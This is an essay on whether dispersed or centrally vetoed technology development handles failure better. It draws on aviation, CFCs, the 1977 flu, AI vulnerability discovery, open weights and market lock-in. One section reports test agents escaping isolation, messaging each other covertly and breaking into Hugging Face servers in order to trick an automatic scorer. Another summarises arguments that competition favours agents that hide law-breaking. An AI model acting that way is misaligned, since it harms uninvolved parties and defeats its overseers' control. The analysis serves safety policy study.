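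It is much harder to separate the freedom to start a trial from the absence of anyone who can stop it. Early modern Europe had much of both, and planned economies had little of either. Modern medicine comes closer to separating them, because many companies are free to develop drugs but a regulator in each country can forbid their sale. The industry still produces new drugs, so a veto before wide release does not end innovation, although it may slow it.

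Historical comparisons cannot include a catastrophe that left no one to record it. Suppose that a thousand worlds developed nuclear weapons and each had an even chance of destroying itself. About 500 would survive, and historians in all of them would find no final catastrophe in their past, just as they would if the weapons had been harmless. Humanity's survival so far is therefore weak evidence that its experiments were safe. Similarly, people's survival of the 1945 nuclear test is weak evidence that it could not have ignited the atmosphere, a fear Ord (2022) discusses, although the physicists' calculations are good evidence.

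The bias is much weaker for smaller losses, because bankrupt firms leave accounts and defeated states leave neighbours who describe what happened. We can therefore learn a fair amount from history about whether societies with dispersed authority find more good technologies, but very little about how often dispersing authority would lead to ruin.

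## Do failures stay local, and do people learn from them?

Failures short of a catastrophe leave survivors and records, so we can check whether people learned from them. Wildavsky's preference for resilience assumes that they usually do. A failure improves a system under five conditions:

- People notice it soon.
- They trace it to its cause.
- Something limits the harm.
- Somebody can still correct the fault.
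- The lesson reaches others who could make the same mistake.

All five conditions must hold. If each has an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all five hold is about 33%.

### Commercial aviation

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that one airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. By that measure, flying became about 39 times safer. Better engines, radar and flight simulators explain part of the improvement, as do the institutions that investigate crashes and get the causes fixed.

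In January 1954 a de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, broke up over the Mediterranean. The airline grounded its Comets, modified them without knowing the cause, and resumed flights in March. A second Comet broke up in April. British investigators then put a Comet's cabin in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure to imitate thousands of flights, until the metal cracked at the corner of a window. They published their findings, which rival manufacturers used.

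A company has little reason to pay for an inquiry that may embarrass it and help its competitors. Rules dating from 1951 under an international convention therefore require a country to investigate aircraft accidents on its territory.

Airlines didn't always share what they knew about near misses. In 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach instruction near Washington and narrowly avoided a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. In 1976 the US government set up a confidential system, run by NASA, where pilots from any airline can report mistakes.

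Certification forces the aviation industry to apply lessons from failures. An authority must approve each aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it, and can later order every operator to fix a fault. Manufacturers still compete over what to build, but this is not decentralised development, because the authority can forbid a design in advance.

A central authority can also fail. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after software responded to a faulty sensor by pushing the nose down. The US regulator had left much of the certification work to Boeing. After the first crash, the regulator's analysts estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. China's regulator grounded the plane the day after the second crash, two days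 before the US regulator did. Having several regulators helped because each could stop flights without waiting for the others.

Nobody can say exactly how much of aviation's improvement came from these rules. Barnett and Reig Torra found that passengers in the countries with the worst records faced well over ten times the risk of those in the safest countries. Airlines everywhere buy mostly the same Boeing and Airbus models, so design cannot explain the gap. Maintenance, training and oversight probably explain much of it, but the safer countries are also richer.

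### Chlorofluorocarbons

Plane crashes are hard to miss, but chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) did their damage invisibly. Manufacturers introduced these gases around 1930 as a safe replacement for poisonous refrigerants, and they were safe for the people in the room. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about 40%.

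Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and production of ozone-destroying chemicals has since fallen by about 99%. The ozone layer is recovering slowly because the gases stay in the air for so long. CFC-12, one of the most common, has an average lifetime of about 100 years, so about 61% of it is still in the air 50 years after emissions stop. UN-backed scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

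The harm from CFCs was global and people noticed it late, but they could still correct it because a few companies made most of the gases, substitutes were available, and the damage grew slowly enough for countries to negotiate. Independent scientists discovered the problem, but solving it took a treaty, because a country that gave up CFCs alone would have paid the whole cost for a small share of the benefit. Monitoring also made the treaty easier to enforce. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

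### The 1977 influenza

The H1N1 influenza virus disappeared from human populations in 1957, when a different influenza virus replaced it. H1N1 reappeared in northern China in May 1977 and soon spread around the world. Most patients were under about 26, because older people had been exposed to the virus before 1957 and were immune.

Virologists found in 1978 that the 1977 H1N1 influenza virus closely resembled strains from about 1950. Influenza normally picks up several hundred genetic changes in 27 years of passing between people, so this virus had almost certainly spent most of that time in a freezer. A 1976 outbreak of a related swine influenza at an American army base had given laboratories a reason to thaw old H1N1 samples.

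It is less clear how the virus got out. Michelle Rozo and Gigi Gronvall argued in 2015 that a vaccine trial was more likely than a laboratory accident, partly because outbreaks began in several places at nearly the same time. The virologist Peter Palese reported that a Chinese colleague, Chu Chi-Ming, had told him about trials that exposed several thousand military recruits to live virus. This account is second-hand, and no government has confirmed it.

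By the time doctors noticed the 1977 outbreak, nobody could contain the virus. If each patient infects 1.5 others and each round of infection takes three days, one case leads to about 58 new cases in the tenth round, a month later, and about 3,300 in the twentieth. By a commonly repeated estimate, the pandemic killed 700,000 people. The virus's descendants circulated until 2009.

Not every laboratory escape ends this way. In 1978 a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England, caught the disease and died. Officials isolated and vaccinated her contacts, and the only other person to fall ill was her mother, who recovered. Smallpox spreads mainly once patients are visibly ill, and the vaccine still works if given shortly after exposure. Similar carelessness can therefore kill one person or hundreds of thousands, depending on which virus escapes.

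### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two employees of the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

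The agents were taking a test of their ability to exploit flaws in software. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the early explanation that they broke in to steal the answers. After reading the agents' written reasoning, Wijk and colleagues concluded that most were trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Hiding the answers better would prevent theft, but these agents also needed an acceptable way to give up. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

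OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On June 27 an alert led staff to similar behaviour, but they advised that the test could continue, according to OpenAI's technical report. After the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the company repaired the system and resumed testing. The agents found another way out and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

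The harm was modest. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. But Hugging Face had not agreed to the trial, and OpenAI's controls did little to limit the harm. Wijk and colleagues say activity dropped on July 12 because many agents' runs ended and there was nothing useful for tricking the scorer.

OpenAI then quarantined the model mainly responsible. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in one kind of training and says that the company's largest planned training run remains on hold. Staff who receive the most serious alerts must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards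 after security incident* (2026). OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. However, it improved those monitors with hindsight, and the next incident may look different.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models reached real organisations during tests, so other developers need the lesson too. OpenAI published detailed accounts and let outsiders read over a thousand transcripts. But it did so voluntarily, could remove non-public information from the outsiders' report, and agreed with them on a scope that excluded the quality of its safeguards. AI companies are now roughly where airlines were before crash investigations became compulsory. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation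 of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, wants investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after American plane crashes, by law if necessary. METR itself wants companies to log such incidents, with independent researchers investigating or at least reviewing the worst.

### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

The skill that let these agents break into servers can also help defenders find weaknesses first. By 13 November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software vulnerabilities published that year, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

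It also reports that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. Because the number of flaws has doubled, that steady share means about 1,400 exploited flaws instead of about 670. Other counts, which use different criteria, show slower growth. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37% while published flaws rose 105%. Google counted 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, a 67% increase in the monthly rate (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

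Repairs are not keeping up with the discovery of flaws, at least in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses its Mythos model to find flaws, and the company keeps a public ledger of those in open-source projects. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's count of the ledger on 2 November found 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers without a recorded fix, a repair rate of about 4%. Anthropic's dashboard for the same date shows 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported, or 12% (Anthropic, 2026). *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found a similar mismatch in September, when the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws and the ledger showed 202.

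The backlog is growing even on the more generous figures. Between early September and early November, the number of patched flaws rose by 208. Over the same period, Anthropic added 11,813 candidate flaws, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Many candidates may not need a fix. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of Anthropic's reports and confirmed six low-severity vulnerabilities. If that proportion held for the new candidates, about 2,800 would be real, which is still more than 13 times the number of new patches.

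The bottleneck is the number of people available to review and fix flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities but had been able to review only about 6,000. Large companies with paid security staff seem to cope better. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that they fix flaws in their own products without appearing in the ledger, and Anthropic reports that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times the usual number of patches.

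Slow repair changes the argument that better tools eventually help defenders, which assumed that they fix everything they find. Suppose again that attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability p, but that defenders repair only a share r of their finds in time. Attackers can then use a given flaw with probability

p × (1 − rp).

The table shows how many of 100 flaws attackers could use, on average.

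| Share of flaws each side finds | All finds repaired | 90% repaired | Half repaired | 12% repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 28 | 38 | 47 |
| 90% | 9 | 17 | 50 | 80 |
| 99% | 1 | 11 | 50 | 87 |

If defenders repair half or fewer of the flaws they find, better tools for both sides never reduce the number of usable flaws. The 12% column is probably too pessimistic a forecast, because patches take time and many of Anthropic's reports were recent. Attackers also ignore most flaws. Of the 442 that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, it knows of only two that have been exploited. Hinton reports that researchers at the networking company Cisco expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. Until then, funding maintainers may improve security more than another tool for finding flaws.

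In software, attackers also learn from failures. A published patch shows them what was broken, and Google's researchers found that attackers are getting better at using AI to turn patches into attacks on people who haven't installed them.

### Releases that nobody can recall

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that determine how it behaves. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can withdraw it, as OpenAI did after the break-in. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them and run the model without the company's knowledge. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of a language model called LLaMA, and somebody posted them online within about a week. Meta sent takedown requests, but these could not delete the copies already on people's machines.

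A developer who finds a fault in a published model can release a safer version, just as a software company can release a patch. Unlike the owner of a faulty browser, who wants the fix, a criminal who uses a model to help write attacks wants to keep the old version. He can also remove much of a model's safety training with a little further training.

Open weights have advantages for defenders. A hospital can use an open model to search its systems for flaws without sending confidential data to another company, and no one can cut off its access. Defenders whom Anthropic left out of Glasswing could use the model without an invitation. Independent researchers can also study it and find faults that its developer missed. These advantages matter to supporters of d/acc, who want many people to have defensive tools.

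Mistakes last longer when a release can't be withdrawn. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model will enable $1 billion of damage a month. If its developer can withdraw it after one month, the expected damage is $50 million. If the weights are public and defenders need two years to catch up, the expected damage is $1.2 billion. Publication is then worthwhile only if its extra benefits exceed $1.15 billion. A developer can reduce the risk by running the model on its own servers first and publishing the weights later, though this delays the benefits of publication.

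Withholding weights may not keep a capability scarce for long. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to soon be comparable to those in the July incident. If so, a head start is useful mainly for the repairs people complete before it ends.

### Warnings and worst cases

The table applies the five conditions to all the cases.

| Case | Noticed soon | Traced to its cause | Harm limited | Correctable | Lesson reaches others |
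|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane crashes | Yes | Usually | Yes, mostly to those on board | Yes | Yes, by law |
| CFCs | No, after decades | Yes | No | Yes, slowly | Yes, by treaty |
| 1977 influenza | Only after it had spread | Partly | No | No | Hardly |
| Hugging Face break-in | Partly, but staff let the tests continue | Largely | Partly, by chance | Yes | Partly, by choice |
| Software flaws | More often than before | Yes | It varies | Yes, with delays | Yes, attackers included |
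| Misuse of open weights | Often not | With difficulty | It varies | Not by recall | Yes, if anyone detects it |

Accelerationists can read much of this as support. Small failures are useful warnings, and forbidding the trials would have prevented them. The July incident, which OpenAI calls a "warning shot", led the company to spend more on safety and slow its own training. Warnings are most valuable when small and large failures share a cause. United's near miss, for example, contained everything TWA's pilots needed to know. If people keep removing such causes, the risk per trial falls, and the cumulative chance of ruin need not approach certainty.

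But somebody has to act on the warning. The staff who investigated the alert on June 27 found the agents' message board and linked it to the test, but did not stop the test. OpenAI changed its rules only in response to a break-in at another company. Commercial pressure to keep testing may have contributed, although the published accounts do not establish that.

Critics also argue that small failures do not reveal the size of the largest possible one. Suppose that people have seen n failures and that the next one comes from the same distribution. The chance that it will be the worst so far is 1 ÷ (n + 1), or 1% after 99 failures. How much worse depends on the tail. If the chance of a harm greater than x falls in proportion to x^(−α), and the worst harm so far is M, then

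average size of the next record = M × α ÷ (α − 1).

The next record failure is on average 1.5 times as bad as the last if α is 3, and 11 times as bad if α is 1.1. A long list of small failures provides little evidence about which value is right, because very few of them come from the tail. For AI the distribution is also changing, since each generation of models can do more than the last.

The critics' point means that we need evidence other than the record of past failures to expect a limit on their size, though it does not prove that an enormous failure is possible. In aviation, the number of people a plane can hold limits the deaths in an accident. The worst, a collision between two jumbo jets on Tenerife in 1977, killed 583. A laboratory has a similar limit if it handles only viruses that cannot spread between people. Nobody has identified such a limit for agents that can copy their methods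 from one computer to the next.

The damage from CFCs could also have been much worse. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than the chlorine in CFCs. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the chemist Paul Crutzen said he thought that if industry had chosen similar compounds containing bromine, the ozone hole would have appeared everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before scientists knew enough to explain it.

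## Do many developers stay different, and what does competition select?

The case for decentralised development also requires that many developers keep producing different technologies and that competition favours the ones that benefit people. Having many developers does not guarantee either. Some technologies improve as more people use them, which can drive out the alternatives, and a product can sell well while harming people who never bought it.

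### How a market tips

An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Each time somebody draws a ball at random, they put it back and add another of the same colour. If the first ball is blue, the chance that the next is blue rises from one half to two thirds. The first few draws largely decide the long-run share of blue balls. As Hand explains in *History Matters*, that share settles down after many draws, but every share is equally likely before the first draw.

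Both colours usually survive in this urn. But if a colour's chance of being drawn rises faster than its share of the balls, one colour takes over. In Hand's second version, a colour with two thirds of the balls has an 84% chance of being drawn next, and one with three quarters has a 93% chance.

The economist W. Brian Arthur argued that customers' choices between technologies can follow the second pattern. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), the cause is increasing returns to adoption, meaning that each new user makes a technology more attractive to the next. This can happen because engineers learn from experience with it, or because more people can exchange files. Two kinds of customer arrive in random order, one naturally preferring technology A and the other B, but both benefit from earlier adoptions. Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives payoffs adapted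 from Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In the table, a and b are the numbers of people who have already adopted A and B.

| Customer | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Naturally prefers A | 10 + 0.1a | 8 + 0.1b |
| Naturally prefers B | 8 + 0.1a | 10 + 0.1b |

Once A is more than 20 adopters ahead, even customers who naturally prefer B choose A, so B gets no more customers. B can just as easily get ahead and shut out A. If the two kinds of customer are equally common, one technology gains a decisive lead after 441 adoptions on average, but nobody can predict which one.

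Some technologies become more expensive as they spread, and Arthur expects these to share a market with their rivals. Hydroelectric power is an example, because engineers use the best dam sites first.

### Does the worse technology win?

Arthur also considers a case in which all customers are alike. Each receives 10 + 0.1a from A and 4 + 0.3b from B. The first customer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and no one ever chooses B. A hundred customers who all choose A receive about 15 each on average. If they had all chosen B, they would have received about 19.

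In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis reply that a company that owned B could profit by preventing this mistake. With these payoffs, it would have to pay the first 20 customers a total of 63 to choose B. It could then charge the next 80 up to 948 in total without losing any of them to A. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that history often determines which technology people use, but they think markets rarely stay with a technology when people know of a better one and switching would be worth the cost.

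The usual counterexample is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economist Paul David described in 1985 as an inferior design that survived because typists had already learned it. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found virtually no evidence that it was worse than the rival Dvorak keyboard. According to Puffert, the ergonomic studies they cite give Dvorak an advantage of at most 2–6%.

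Puffert answers that people often cannot foresee how much a new technology will improve. The company that owns B will pay the first 20 customers only if it expects B to become better than A. Supporters of decentralisation who think nobody can predict which technologies will work should therefore be cautious about this remedy. They can reply that only one investor has to guess correctly, which is a fair point if that investor can afford the early losses.

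Liebowitz and Margolis make a good case that markets rarely get stuck with a clearly worse standard, but this does not show that markets preserve variety. If buyers correctly choose A, developers may stop improving B, which might have become more useful when conditions changed.

### Many firms using one algorithm

Firms can also become alike by relying on the same tool. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) use "algorithmic monoculture" to mean that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The obvious danger is that one fault affects them all. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a shared algorithm can also do harm when nothing goes wrong, even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces.

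In their model, two firms each hire one person. The firms choose in a random order, and each takes the remaining applicant it ranks highest. A firm can use its own manager's ranking or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

Suppose one of three applicants is outstanding. A manager recognises her 50% of the time, and the algorithm recognises her 70% of the time. Otherwise, each ranks the three at random. The table shows who hires her.

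| Method | Firm 1 hires her | Firm 2 hires her | Either firm hires her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use managers | 46% | 46% | 92% |
| Only firm 1 uses the algorithm | 54% | 41% | 95% |
| Both use the algorithm | 45% | 45% | 90% |

Each firm improves its own chances by adopting the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, but when both adopt it, both do slightly worse than they did with managers. This is because a second manager judging separately may spot an applicant whom the first overlooked, while a second firm using the same ranking repeats the first firm's mistake.

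The loss in this example is small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper bound on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. The result may not carry over to technologies where one shared mistake could do enormous damage.

### How similar AI models are

Different companies' AI models might still provide the second opinion that a single algorithm cannot. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards that rank models. For questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

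| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Random guessing is a low baseline, though, because even people answering independently may choose the same tempting wrong answer. Some of the accurate models' shared "errors" may also be correct answers that the answer key marks wrong. Models' errors are far from random, but the figures probably overstate how much of the similarity comes from how companies build the models.

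These results weaken Naam's hope that people will use different companies' AIs to check one another. On Helm, comparing two models' answers would reveal a disagreement on only 40% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues also had some models mark others' answers, and found that each marker scored weaker models too highly because it shared some of their mistakes.

They then simulated hiring, using 20 language models to rate 60 CVs for 30 jobs. If 20 firms each interviewed a quarter of applicants, chosen independently and at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm instead interviewed the top quarter as rated by a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, so the gap is not all error, but the firms' choices were clearly not independent.

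Similarity in open-ended work is harder to measure. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail, on 100 requests with no single right answer, such as writing a slogan. Each model answered each request 50 times. Software scored how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is identical. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote the same motto for a self-help page.

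Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that high similarity scores are normal for answers to the same request. They found that even pairs of answers expressing different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8, the level Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. The pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains.

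In their own test, they asked 15 models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers used a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and answers about time were among the least varied across 12 topics. Variety also depended on how the request was worded. The most effective rewordings reduced the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers from 48% to about a third.

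Neither group compared the models with people, but Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett that did. It found that models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did. Inventors who all ask AI models for ideas may therefore explore a narrower range than inventors who think separately, unless they ask for something unusual.

### Who supplies AI

Developers may also depend on the same few suppliers. Rahman (2025) argues in *Is Another AI Possible* that a handful of American companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, control most of what AI requires, from advanced chips to rented computing power.

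*Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, which the Decentralization Research Center published in October 2026, is more optimistic. Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen based its map on 36 interviews and nearly 30 working systems, institutions and standards. They found that chip manufacturing and the training of the largest models remain concentrated, but that working alternatives exist at every other layer. They add that these alternatives can be useful without matching the most advanced models.

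The two accounts are compatible, because an alternative can work well and still have few users. The map shows that concentration is not technically inevitable at most layers, but it does not show that customers will choose the alternatives. Some developers are trying to spread a model's training across many separate computers. An opinion piece in Fair Observer reports that a large training run of this kind has succeeded, but that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says models trained this way still lag behind the most advanced ones.

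Counting firms can therefore give a misleading picture of variety. A better measure is

effective number of designs = 1 ÷ (sum of the squares of their market shares).

If a hundred firms each use their own design and have equal shares, the effective number is 100. If each firm builds on one of four models, and each model has a quarter of the market, the effective number is 4. In the earlier calculation with a mean quality of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the best of a hundred independent designs scored about 75. The best of four scores about 60, however many firms build on it. Firms that share a model can still differ in price, service and what they use it for, and their customers may need these differences. But the differences offer little protection against a fault in the model.

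### Success and benefit

Even a market with plenty of variety may select the wrong things, because what spreads is not always what people value. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will tend to favour AI agents that gain influence at people's expense. He calls such agents selfish, but the argument does not require that they have feelings or that anybody designed them to be selfish. It goes roughly as follows:

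1. Companies adapt AI agents to different jobs and give them different limits, so the agents vary.
2. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so it will sometimes earn more.
3. Companies copy the agents that earn most. They also reduce supervision, because checking costs money and an agent may work for months without needing correction.
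4. As agents take over important decisions, including the design of later agents, people lose the ability to reverse the trend.

A small advantage is enough for a trait to become dominant if selection continues for long enough. Suppose 1% of AI agents ignore the law and their numbers grow 5% faster per generation than those of law-abiding agents. They would become the majority after about 94 generations, or about eight years if companies replaced their agents every month. Hendrycks thinks AI generations could eventually pass in minutes.

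The second step depends on what happens to agents that break the law. Suppose breaking a rule earns a company $1 million and the authorities have a 10% chance of catching it. A fine above $10 million makes the offence unprofitable on average, so law-abiding agents do better. Competition therefore need not favour harmful systems. Customers, courts and legislatures already influence which products succeed. The Montreal Protocol, for example, made substitutes for CFCs more profitable than CFCs.

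These influences have limits. Customers have little reason to avoid a product that harms only other people. Fines discourage only the offences that people detect, so competition may also favour agents that hide what they do. If the chance of getting caught falls to 1%, the fine in the example has to exceed $100 million to deter the offence. Hendrycks accepts that people can resist the trend and proposes regulation, better-designed goals and institutions that reward cooperation, so his argument is best read as a prediction about what happens if nobody changes the incentives.

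### When people are no longer needed

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this concern from AI agents to the economy, culture and the state. Their argument has six steps:

1. These systems broadly serve people at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to do so.
2. They serve people partly because people steer them, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they need human work and thought.
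3. If AI replaces that work, the need for people disappears and their ability to steer weakens too. A strike has little effect if machines can do the strikers' jobs.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful results, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another. Companies that grow rich from AI can use their money to influence governments, which may then write rules that make them richer.
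6. People could permanently lose control of their future, and might eventually be unable to meet their basic needs.

This can happen without an AI rebelling or a dictator seizing power. Competition between many firms could even speed it up, because a company that keeps people in charge may lose business to one that does not. People also need not become poorer at first. Kulveit and colleagues report that consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output. If output tripled while consumer spending stayed the same, that share would fall to about 23%, and producers would have less reason to care what consumers wanted.

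The reply about customers, liability and law is weaker here, because the argument predicts that these influences will fade, but it still has some force. Retired people do no paid work, yet they vote and receive government pensions. Countries that depend on oil revenue are a rough comparison, because their governments need less tax from citizens' work. Many are undemocratic, but Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them. This suggests that laws made while people have economic power may still protect them after they lose it, although oil never replaced workers throughout an economy.

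The argument also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped before AI could do most jobs, the third step would not occur. The outcome may therefore not be inevitable, though this criticism gives no reason to expect progress to stop in time.

If either argument is right, adding more competitors will not solve the problem, because every firm faces the same pressure. A single developer might not solve it either, since a monopoly can also replace its workers. A rule that applies to all firms can help, because a company then no longer loses business for being careful.

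### Central rules that keep alternatives alive

Central rules can also increase variety. An interoperability rule, for example, requires competing products to work together. If such a rule made A and B fully compatible in Arthur's first example, each user would benefit from everybody who had adopted either technology. Customers who naturally prefer B would get 8 + 0.1(a + b) from A and 10 + 0.1(a + b) from B, so they would always choose B. The others would always choose A, and both technologies would survive.

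In 1968 the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that the telephone company AT&T could not forbid customers to connect other firms' devices if those devices did no harm. Over the following years, other companies sold answering machines, fax machines and modems for use on the network. By preventing AT&T from keeping its system closed, the rule gave many other companies the freedom to experiment. However, a fault in a common connection can affect every product that uses it.

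Public money can also keep a technology in use, but Arthur warns that the timing and amount matter. Suppose A is 120 adopters ahead in his first example. A subsidy of less than 10 for each new user of B changes nobody's choice. A subsidy between 10 and 14 wins over the customers who prefer B and leaves the rest with A. Above 14, every new customer chooses B, and B may eventually displace A. To keep both technologies in use, the government would have to stay within this narrow range, adjusting the subsidy as the lead changed.

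Funding experiments early is easier, and there is a good economic reason to do it. Liebowitz and Margolis describe a model by the economist Robin Cowan in which each trial of a technology reveals something about its quality. A planner who counts everyone's benefit may try more options before the market settles than private customers would, because customers have little reason to pay for knowledge that mainly helps others.

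Government support can also reduce variety. Hand recounts Cowan's history of nuclear power, in which light-water reactors gained an early advantage because the US Navy had studied them for submarines. By the end of the 31 years Cowan examined, light-water reactors made up about 70% of all reactors. A government that wants variety therefore has to fund several rival designs and leave other people free to fund the ones it rejects.
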